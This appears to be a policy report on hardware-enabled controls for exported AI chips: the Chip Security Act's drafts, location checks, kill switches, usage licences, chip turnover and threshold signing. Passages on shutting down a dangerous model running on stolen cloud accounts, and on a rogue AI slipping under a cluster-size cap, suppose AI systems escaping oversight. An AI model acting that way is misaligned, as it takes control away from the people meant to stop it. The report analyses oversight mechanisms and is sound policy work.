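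| | May 2025, as introduced | July 2025 draft | March 2026, committee | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered products | Chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090, and similar items | The same, but Commerce may limit them to products marketed for AI data centres | Advanced AI chips | Data-centre products under 3A090, 4A090 and similar codes, excluding ordinary processors and network switches |
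| First deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must verify | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | The same |
| Audits listed as a mechanism | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports to the government | Licensed exporters must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The same | Commerce's rule must require a report when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion | Commerce's rule may require such a report |
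| Stronger measures | Study within one year, then a requirement if Commerce finds any measure appropriate | Study and incentives, then a requirement if appropriate | Study within two years, after which Commerce may impose a requirement | The same |

The June amendment makes a mechanism's job easier by changing what it has to verify. Under the 2025 texts, a chip licensed for Malaysia that turned up in Indonesia would have been in the wrong place. Under the amendment, it would pass unless Commerce had named Indonesia a destination of concern, a category that otherwise covers only countries under a US arms embargo. Timed replies suit this test because they can rule out China more easily than they can identify the country a chip is in.

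The June amendment also gives Commerce more discretion than the text the committee approved. The requirement applied "to the maximum extent practicable" in the March text, but in June it applied only as far as it was consistent with recommendations that Commerce would write. Commerce could set different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and could waive the requirements altogether if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before a waiver.

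### Who has to report a missing chip

The duty to report has changed as much as the mechanism. In May 2025, a licensed exporter had to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was not at the location named in its licence application, had gone to a different user, or had been the target of tampering. An exporter that never checked would have had little to report. It is also unclear whether a chip's failure to respond would have counted as credible information.

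The committee's text would have made Commerce's final rule require a report to the bureau whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that nobody had diverted the chip, once companies had been given a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The bureau would therefore have received a report about servers that a shell company had imported and never switched on, even if nobody had found evidence of smuggling.

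The June amendment changes the wording so that the final rule "may include" that reporting requirement, which leaves Commerce to decide whether missing chips must be reported to the government. Every version also allows Commerce to keep a register of covered chips, with their locations and current users, but none requires it. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory, partly because inspectors could later use it to verify compliance with an international treaty on AI.

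### An off switch: not required, not forbidden

None of the four versions requires a way to disable chips remotely. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which summarises the committee's text for Congress, mentions possible audits, legal attestations and location trackers, but no means of stopping a chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) likewise reports that the Act would show where chips were but would not let anyone deactivate those diverted by smugglers.

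The May 2025 text nevertheless left room for such a switch. It would have required Commerce to study, within a year, "workload verification methods" and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, among other things. A usage licence would fit that description. If Commerce judged a measure appropriate, it would then have had to require it within two years. A Commerce Secretary who wanted usage licences could therefore have made them compulsory by about 2029 without another vote in Congress.

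The July 2025 draft appears to strike both items from the study, and the June 2026 amendment omits them. Both texts also contain a clause on how to interpret the law. In the June version, nothing in the law "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here would include the region-locked chips that IAPS suggested.

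The clause means only that the Act does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch. It does not forbid the Secretary from requiring one, and another provision preserves whatever enforcement powers Commerce already has under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export control law. Chip makers could also add a kill switch voluntarily.

Whether Commerce could use the Chip Security Act itself to impose a kill switch is less clear. The June amendment lets Commerce study "any other method" it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of chips, and require enhanced mechanisms afterwards. Nvidia's lawyers would presumably reply that Congress singled out kill switches to exclude them. Commerce has a weak argument from the plain wording, and an administration that did not want a legal dispute could point to the kill-switch clause.

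Under the same list in the June amendment, the Act does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Given this and the clause on kill switches, Commerce would not have to require anything close to flexHEG's sealed case and self-destructing circuits. A firmware update like the one Petrie proposed for usage licences would need no physical changes, but it would still fall under the clause on functionality.

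### Whether inspections alone would satisfy it

Inspections would probably not have been enough under the May 2025 text, because it required the mechanism to be on the product before export, and an inspector can visit a data centre only after the chips have arrived.

Since July 2025, the Act's text has been such that audits alone could be enough. The June amendment requires "a chip security mechanism", and its definition of that term begins with periodic on-site audits or inventories. Commerce, not the company, would choose the mechanism, and it would have to believe that audits allowed "reliable verification". If Commerce accepted them, no chip would need to respond to a message. Press summaries that describe the Act as requiring location tracking, such as The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, fit the first text better than the later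 ones.

The second option in the definition involves even less contact with the chips. An American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce trusts could periodically attest that all its chips were accounted for, if it kept continuous, secure control over their operation, repair and disposal. This attestation is a company's signed assurance, unrelated to a chip's remote attestation. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could satisfy the Act this way, while a nearby Malaysian company submitted to audits.

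Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. The objection is sound. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first, which is why nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits as well as scheduled ones. Prosecutors say men affiliated with Supermicro also used replica servers to fool inspectors. Commerce could write random visits into its rule, but the text doesn't require it to.

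The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to require ten more full-time staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million up to 2031. Their listed tasks are finishing the regulations, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. Visiting data centres abroad is not among them, so exporters and whoever they hire would presumably do most of the auditing.

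The office also found that the cost to private companies would be below $214 million, the 2026 legal threshold for a significant mandate. This finding is a poor guide to what tracking would cost Nvidia, because exporters of these chips already need a licence and the office does not count a new licence condition as a mandate. It covers only companies without a licence, which would have to hand over information they already have.

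### How long the stronger measures could take

If the June text became law in late December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms by about July 2027, propose a rule by about September and issue the final rule by December. It would then have until the end of 2028 to assess what enhancements were needed, and could take two more years to require them. Rehman points out that better mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment. The original bill allowed three years.

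Rehman assumes that pressure from industry, mainly the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. The texts don't show who asked for what, though all the changes go in the direction chip makers wanted. The deadlines are also upper limits, so Commerce could move faster.

Even under the June amendment, Commerce's assessment of enhancements would have to examine how easily an owner could tamper with or disable each method, and estimate what it would cost to defeat the methods "at-scale". That would be useful because there is still no reliable estimate of this cost for AI chips.

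### Where the bill stands

As of 3 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law, and Congress had not published a final text of the defence bill that might include it. In August 2025, Huizenga had drafted an amendment to add the act to the previous year's defence bill, but the attempt failed.

In July 2026, a news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks' office (*Tech*, 2026) reported that the Senate's package of changes to its defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. All three were in the Senate's version by 11 November, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026), though other reports that week still described them as under consideration. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that lawmakers were circulating revised wording, so the final provisions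 may differ from the June amendment on any of the points above.

Support for chip restrictions has grown since the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed broke in late October. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, both favour including them in the defense bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers by mid-November but had not endorsed them.

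Attaching the chip measures to the defence bill is attractive because presidents rarely refuse to sign it. Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns on the issue as head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). His estimate covers the bills as a group.

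### Bills and rules about sales and rentals

The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block export licences for advanced chips bound for countries such as China, much as it can review arms sales. The MATCH Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China and servicing it there. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate how Chinese companies rent advanced chips in overseas data centres.

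Commerce already regulates rentals through an interim rule of 16 November 2026. The rule requires an export licence for chips going to any data centre that will give companies headquartered in China or other listed countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

These measures address problems that a location check can't solve. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Those chips would be in China with permission, so a check would find no diversion. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, a check would likewise show the chip where it should be. The rental rule makes data centres investigate who owns and controls their customers, information that no chip can provide.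 The seven companies that Commerce blacklisted on 23 November were Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms.

All of these bills and rules also leave the chips unchanged. A data centre that lied about its customers could lose its supply of new chips, but the chips it already had would keep working.

### Nvidia's own tracking

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool can also indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia would not say at the time whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

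On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that certain cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its anti-smuggling technology to track their advanced chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This was three days before Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, and Nvidia also signalled that it was open to government limits on exports to US adversaries. Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 GPUs, which is comparable to the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone imported.

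The requirement goes beyond what Nvidia could do about Megaspeed a year earlier, when it had to send people to count boxes. If Nvidia's software reports regularly, the company should notice within days when a large group of chips stops reporting. Commerce might be in a worse position under the June amendment, since it could settle for periodic audits.

But the requirement is a company policy, so Nvidia decides which providers it covers and can relax it. There is no public sign that Nvidia has to share what it learns with the government. Nvidia says most of its chips go through resellers and server makers, which are not cloud providers. It also says its chips contain no kill switch, so its remaining sanction against a provider that evades tracking is to refuse further orders, as it did with Megaspeed.

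The June amendment would accept location checks that use secure software or firmware and a trusted landmark server. Nvidia has been developing a check that times a chip's communication with Nvidia's own servers. Commerce could approve that check if it trusted Nvidia to run the servers. Nvidia would then be locating its own customers' chips for the government, and the value of the results would depend on whether Commerce could audit them.

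### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, the month of the committee's vote. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gave a different account in a November interview published by MIT Technology Review. He said Nvidia representatives had discussed the technical questions with him privately and had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". The magazine pointed out that this went further than anything Nvidia had said in public.

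Foster's evidence is weak on its own. He co-sponsors the bill, and he said Nvidia never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster also said he had not asked why Nvidia didn't adopt tracking voluntarily if it was feasible.

Nvidia's conduct since then supports him. The company makes foreign cloud providers use its tracking technology, so it can hardly maintain that tracking is infeasible. The H100 prototypes also suggest that tracking is feasible, though their published results are sparse.

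The association still has a point when it says "untested". Nobody has published a trial in which owners tried to deceive a location check on Nvidia's data-centre chips, and a tool that shows honest customers which country their chips are in may not catch customers who try to hide it. Foster and the association may both be right, because he was describing what Nvidia could build, while the bill calls for "reliable verification" of diversion.

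The dispute matters legally because the June amendment limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment. If industry persuaded Commerce that timed replies were not ready by then, the first rule could require audits and attestations instead. But feasibility is no longer an argument against the bill as a whole, since companies have done audits for years.

Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that location checks by signal would be the cheapest of the three methods. Cost would therefore not be much of a reason to choose audits. Infobae also reports that MIT Technology Review considers signal checks the hardest to evade.

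### Laws that would stop something

Foster plans to go further. He has said he will introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and to verify it before connecting. This would write the usage licence into law, and it would raise the same questions about renewal periods and spare licences as Petrie's design. His party will control both chambers of Congress from January, which improves the bill's prospects. But every version of the Chip Security Act since July 2025 whose wording on the subject is public has avoided kill switches, and the committee approved the Act unanimously in March.

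A July 2026 bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of powerful AI models. Because it targets models, it could in principle apply to a dangerous model running in a data centre in Virginia. The Chip Security Act would not apply there, because it concerns exported hardware, and the June amendment states that the Act does not cover chips in the United States.

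Under the Chip Security Act, officials might learn that a chip was in the wrong place but would have no way to stop it. The July bill would give them the authority to stop a model, but somebody would have to carry out the order. A developer or cloud company that still controlled its servers could do so within minutes. If the model were running on stolen accounts at several companies, officials would first have to find it, and a location check would not help.

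Nvidia's September 2026 hardware monitor for AI agents includes a switch controlled by the operator of the machines, not by Nvidia or the government.

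## How many chips would carry the controls, and how soon?

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the computing power of roughly 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million H100-equivalents were running, assuming new chips take around three months to be installed. None of those chips needs a usage licence to work, and a rule that applied only to new chips would not affect them.

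### Four groups of chips

How hard it is to add a control depends on who holds the chip and what is already inside it.

| Chips | What someone could add | Could the owner refuse? | Published lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-designed chips not yet sold | Location checks, proof of the work done, an off switch | Only by not buying | Months for firmware, 18 months to four years for new circuits |
| Sold chips that new firmware could control | Location checks and usage licences | Yes, by not installing it | Three to six months for a licence check |
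| Sold chips that need added hardware | Monitoring of the chip's work, and some power to block it | Yes, by keeping technicians out | Under two years to design and test, then fitting |
| Chips outside US control, such as Huawei's | Nothing without the cooperation of the maker or its government | The US has no update to offer | None |

Controls are easiest to add to new chips, because the maker decides what goes into them. Controls that need only firmware could ship as soon as engineers wrote them, but a tamper-resistant meter or off switch needs new circuits. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take four years after development to become widespread enough. If work began in January 2027, the first chips with these features would arrive between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and enough chips would carry them between mid-2032 and 2035. Nvidia's Rubin generation is already shipping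 and its successor, Feynman, is due in 2028, so even the fastest schedule would miss Rubin and probably the first Feynman chips.

Firmware for chips already sold is much quicker to write. Petrie estimated that firmware for a usage licence would take three to six months. Nobody appears to have published a similar estimate for location checks, but Nvidia already has tracking software that it can require cloud providers to use. The regulator would also need landmark servers for location checks or a system for issuing licences, and setting these up could take longer than writing the firmware.

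Nvidia can sign an update but can't install it on a machine that someone else runs. It could pressure owners to install it by withholding new chips or technical support. Owners who did might be unable to reverse the update, because the H100 can block outdated firmware.

Epoch AI found that five companies Congress could regulate directly (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025. Google and Amazon also design some of their own chips, and they write and install the firmware for those chips themselves. Most refusals to install a firmware update would come from the owners of the other 29%, and holders of smuggled chips would have the most reason to refuse. An update is therefore a good way to reach lawful owners, including those whose servers an intruder might hijack, but a poor way to regain control of smuggled chips.

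Sold chips older than the H100 would need extra hardware because they don't support remote attestation. But chips sold before 2024 are probably no more than a tenth of the computing power sold by the end of 2025, and many of those are H100s. A more likely reason for a regulator to want extra hardware is that it doesn't trust the main chip's security. Scher and Thiergart thought remote location checks would require either newly made chips or a second processor beside each existing one, because they were designing for treaties, under which a state might try to extract the key already in the chip. IAPS, which had ordinary commercial customers in mind, expected that key to be enough, and for those customers it probably is.

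Baker and colleagues list two kinds of device that could work with existing chips. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange, and sensors measure quantities such as power use. The strongest taps would require redesigning the hardware around the chip, and chips with poor built-in security might need replacing if a treaty relied on that security. A governance module in the network card could also block traffic between servers.

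Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If making and fitting the modules took another year, a project that began in January 2027 would finish around the end of 2029.

Installing the modules would take a manageable amount of labour. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. If they were all in eight-GPU servers and a technician needed four hours to fit one module to each server, about 1,100 people could do the work in a year. But the technicians would need the owners' permission to enter, and someone would have to know where the servers were.

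### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

Even if no owner accepted an update, chips without controls would become a smaller part of the total as makers sold new ones. Suppose that total computing power grows by a factor g each year, that every new chip carries the control from the day the rule begins, and that no old chip retires. After t years the total is gᵗ times its original size, while the uncontrolled part has not changed, so:

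uncontrolled share = 1 ÷ gᵗ

Estimates of g, the factor by which total computing power grows each year, vary with the period and the chips included. Epoch AI put it at 2.3 for Nvidia's chips since 2019 and 3.3 for all major designers since 2022. The total roughly tripled in 2025. The latest estimate, from a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is 2.6. Sales data support this figure. The computing power that makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate.

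| Yearly growth | Basis | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Illustration of a slowdown | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2.3 times | Nvidia chips since 2019 | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| 2.6 times | Latest estimate | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 times | All chips in 2025 | 33% | 11% | 4% |

If computing power grew 2.6 times a year, only about 2% of it would be uncontrolled after four years. The four years of deployment that Ansari cites therefore imply either slower growth or a very strict definition of "widespread."

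Slower growth is quite possible. Companies are spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, and Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that rapid growth in that spending is not guaranteed after 2026. Epoch AI also sees some sign that quarterly additions are already growing more slowly, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin sales begin to count.

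The formula also assumes that every new chip carries the control immediately. A control built into new circuits would arrive with one chip generation while the maker was still selling the previous one, as Nvidia is selling both Blackwell and Rubin this year. The Chip Security Act would leave out still more chips, because it covers exports but not chips in the United States.

Ignoring retirements makes less difference for the first few years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips either, because AI hardware generally lasts several years and recent sales are much larger than older ones. Over a longer period, retirements would shrink the stock of uncontrolled chips. But if new chips needed licences, a chip that worked without one would be worth more to anyone with something to hide, who might keep it running long after a cloud company would have scrapped it.

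### What the last 8% could do

The formula assumes that no chip retires, so the 8% of chips still uncontrolled after three years are all the AI chips that existed when the rule began. Their share falls only because the total number of chips grows.

About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.6 times in 2026, it would reach about 52 million by the end of this year. This is plausible, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million in 2026. A rule that began in January 2027 and applied only to new chips would leave all 52 million uncontrolled, about 30 times the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. These sales estimates are typically off by up to about 1.5 times in either direction, but even the low end would leave far more computing power uncontrolled than OpenAI was using.

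Nobody could use all those chips together, because thousands of owners hold them in different places. But 1% of them would be 520,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as the Indiana campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If their owner could link them, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in just over six days at 35% of peak speed, the rate used in the earlier licence calculation. In groups of eight, they could run about 65,000 copies of a model that fits on one H100 server. That number is rough because it depends more on memory than on arithmetic, which is what H100-equivalents measure.

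Turnover also looks slower when measured in devices instead of computing power, and inspectors and technicians fitting modules have to deal with devices. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, 31% more than in 2025, so most of the growth in computing power comes from stronger chips. If unit sales kept growing at 31% a year, chips sold in 2025 and 2026 would still make up about a quarter of all the AI chips Nvidia had sold from the start of 2025 to the end of 2029.

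At the current growth rate, each month of delay adds about 4 million H100-equivalents to the stock of chips without controls. That stock would reach about 135 million by December 2027, when Commerce's final rule could be due under the June version of the Chip Security Act. A firmware update for chips already sold could shrink it much faster than waiting for owners to replace them. If the five largest owners updated all their chips at the end of 2026 and the other owners updated 90% of theirs, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents would still lack controls. That is nearly as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and they would belong to the owners least willing to cooperate.

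### Huawei's output

The United States can't add the controls to chips that Chinese companies design and make. The largest Chinese designer is Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the main alternative to Nvidia's chips in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, a World Journal article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, also gives about 1.5 million for 2026, citing people familiar with Huawei's plans.

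Each Ascend is much weaker than a current Nvidia chip, so the 1.5 million amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output for the year, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's margin of error. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents between July and September alone.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. AI chips need this memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of this year's Ascend chips use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smugglers, and that the stockpile will run out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If smugglers supplied ten times as much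 usable memory as China made in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's chips put a floor under the uncontrolled share. If a fraction c of each year's new computing power comes from makers that don't add the control, then:

uncontrolled share = 1 ÷ gᵗ + c × (1 − 1 ÷ gᵗ)

Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are about 3% of the roughly 32 million that all makers will add in 2026. If c, the share of new computing power without controls, were 3% and total computing power grew 2.6 times a year, 8.5% of the total would be uncontrolled after three years, compared with 5.7% if all new chips had controls. The uncontrolled share would never fall below 3%. Chips from other Chinese designers would raise it further, since Huawei is the only Chinese designer in Epoch AI's sales count.

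A small share of the world's computing power can support large projects. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and should have 141,000 by early 2028. Its current capacity is only 7% of that of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but at the effective speed assumed above it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks. It would probably take longer in practice, because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently than Nvidia's does.

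Few of Huawei's AI chips are likely to leave China for now. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has said the company has no plans for large-scale exports because demand at home exceeds supply, though some countries with urgent needs may get limited quantities. So for at least the next year or two, Huawei is a weak alternative for foreign buyers who dislike American tracking.

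A few countries and companies dominate chip making, but that may change before controls built into new circuits become common. Chinese chip makers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips, from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to World Journal. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei can catch up this decade, even if it follows its roadmap and Chinese memory makers meet their expansion targets. Ansari is more worried about timing, because the strongest controls would take about as long to develop and spread as the dominance of those few countries and companies will last. Controls on Huawei's chips would also need China's agreement, and China would be unlikely to let an American company hold the keys.

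## Who would hold the off switch, and what could go wrong?

Whoever holds the private key that signs usage licences decides which chips keep working, and the designers have mostly left open who that should be. Petrie treats the question as outside the scope of his 2025 design, though he mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement. CNAS had earlier suggested the chip's manufacturer or a regulator. Governments could also build a fixed public rule into the chip, so that nobody decides which chips keep working.

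### The candidates

A chipmaker could start soonest, because it already signs its chips' firmware and certifies their public keys. But it makes its money from the customers it would have to cut off, and it may not be able to resist its own government. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026, and the company reinstated him 11 days later after the White House intervened, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He told House members that Vice President JD Vance had phoned the board to urge his return. A White House with that much influence could probably get Nvidia to stop renewing a foreign customer's licences.

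A single government would have the legal authority to order a shutdown and could act quickly, but its policy could also change quickly. In May 2025 the Trump administration reversed its predecessor's limits on chip exports to many countries. That August it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell chips in China if the US government took 15% of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Today, changes like these affect future shipments. If Washington also signed usage licences, such changes could affect chips that foreign buyers had already paid for.

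Several governments could hold the power jointly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an international body that would agree on a standard design, oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, chips and data centres. They think a basic version could grow fairly quickly, but governments that currently distrust one another would have to agree first.

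Under a fixed rule, nobody would make the decision. Petrie and colleagues describe flexHEG chips that could revert to such a rule, a cap on cluster size. Chips in a cluster would check that their combined speed was below the cap and would exchange data with outside chips only very slowly. The owner would report nothing, and nobody could change the outcome by bribing or threatening an official.

However, the rule could not single out a smuggler, and a rogue AI on one eight-GPU server would be well under any plausible cap. The rule would also become less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with less computing power. Petrie and colleagues would set the cap low to allow for this, which would restrict more ordinary users.

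### Sharing the power to sign

Threshold signing lets several holders share the power to sign. A signature is valid only if at least a set number of them take part. In a three-of-five scheme, any three holders can approve a licence.

The simplest way is to give each holder a separate private key and have the chip check for three valid signatures. The other way is to split one private key into five shares. The key can be pictured as the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, with each holder knowing one other point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders have enough information to sign. Infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points, so two holders learn nothing about the key. Holders can calculate parts of a signature separately and combine them, so the whole key never exists in one place.

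If a scheme has n holders and needs k signatures, any k holders can approve an action and any n − k + 1 can block it. The table below assumes that each holder, independently of the others, has a 5% chance of having its key stolen in a given year and a 5% chance of being unreachable on a given day. Both figures are illustrative.

| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves get enough keys in a year | Chance that holders cannot sign on a given day |
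|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring signatures from three of five keyholders is much better than relying on one, both for preventing theft and for making sure something can be signed when needed. Beyond that, extra protection against theft makes it harder to get anything signed.

When the keyholders are signing licence renewals, a high threshold puts a chip's owner at risk, because the chip eventually stops if too few of them sign. If renewals needed all five signatures, any one government could shut down another country's chips by declining to sign. If they needed only two, four holders would have to refuse, but a thief could unlock every chip with two stolen keys.

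With an order to stop, such as a firmware update with a stricter rule, a missing signature leaves the chip running, by contrast. Requiring more signatures therefore protects owners from abuse but slows the response to an emergency, because the order can't go out until the last required holder signs. If five holders took 1, 2, 6, 12 and 48 hours to sign, a three-of-five order would go out after six hours and a five-of-five order after two days.

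If the holders rely on refusing licence renewals, six hours of deliberation adds little to the delay, because the chips keep running until their current licences expire, which can take up to seven days. Those hours would matter more if licences lasted one day, or if a cooperative cloud company were waiting for permission to shut down its servers.

### What China asked and what Nvidia answered

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia sold for the Chinese market. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), justified the summons by saying that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. The regulator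 told Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" and hand over supporting documents.

The regulator did not name the experts or publish evidence that the H20 could be shut down remotely. The concern had some basis, since Petrie had written in 2024 that the H100 appeared to have the security features a licence check would need. But Nvidia would have to write firmware for that check, and owners would have to install it. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no back doors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025).

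Days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argues mainly that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", whereas engineers protect systems with several layers of defence so that no one failure is fatal. He adds that companies are expected to repair weaknesses in their chips. When researchers found the processor flaws known as Spectre and Meltdown, industry and governments worked together to remove the risk.

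Reber also argues that an off switch could endanger people who have nothing to do with AI, because Nvidia's GPUs run CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. He objects to the seller keeping control of a chip the buyer owns, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides you shouldn't be driving.

Usage licences are meant for data-centre AI chips, not for the GPU in a scanner, which makes the list of machines less relevant. Controls could extend to other chips, though. CNAS thought limited controls on consumer GPUs might be useful if export rules ever covered them. Hospitals and banks also use AI services that run in data centres, so some of the risk remains.

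Reber objects to switches that work "without user knowledge and consent", but a published licence that the owner has to request would not fit that description. The parking-brake comparison is harder to answer, because a buyer could agree to the licence at the time of sale but could not withdraw that agreement afterwards. If every advanced chip needed a licence, buyers would also have little choice but to agree.

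### Whether Nvidia has changed its mind

In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tracking service called Fleet Intelligence, which it described as opt-in and installed by customers themselves. The software could read data from a GPU but not change how the GPU worked, and Nvidia repeated that its chips had no kill switches.

The service became mandatory in November 2026 for AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States. They must use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. At the December Senate hearing, Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government had to work together.

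*Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* (Korea JoongAng Daily) cites a TechCrunch report that the software doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. If so, Nvidia might not notice within days that a large group of chips had stopped reporting, and would depend on the customer for the records.

In 2025 Reber defended optional, user-controlled software as "responsible, secure computing". A year later Nvidia required such software for a group of foreign customers. A Chinese or Malaysian buyer could reasonably doubt that a voluntary feature will stay voluntary. The requirement doesn't show that an off switch will follow, and Nvidia has given no sign that it would accept one.

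### The Clipper Chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It protected phone calls from eavesdroppers, but the government kept a copy of each device's key so that investigators could listen. Two federal agencies each held half of the copy, which made it a two-of-two scheme. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption but shut the government out by tampering with the data that led investigators to the right key. The government abandoned the project after strong public opposition.

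The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks are not comparable to the Clipper Chip, which needed new hardware, gave the government access to private conversations and used secret algorithms. A location check could be added through a software update, would not read any data, and would be run openly by companies.

This defence, as it stands, does not cover an off switch. A licence check in firmware would need no new hardware, but Petrie's scattered circuits and a governance module would. The difference in access to data still holds. The issuer of a licence sees the chip's identity and a random number, so a stolen signing key would not expose anyone's conversations, medical records or model weights. Secrecy would depend on the designers, who could publish the circuits and let outsiders inspect them.

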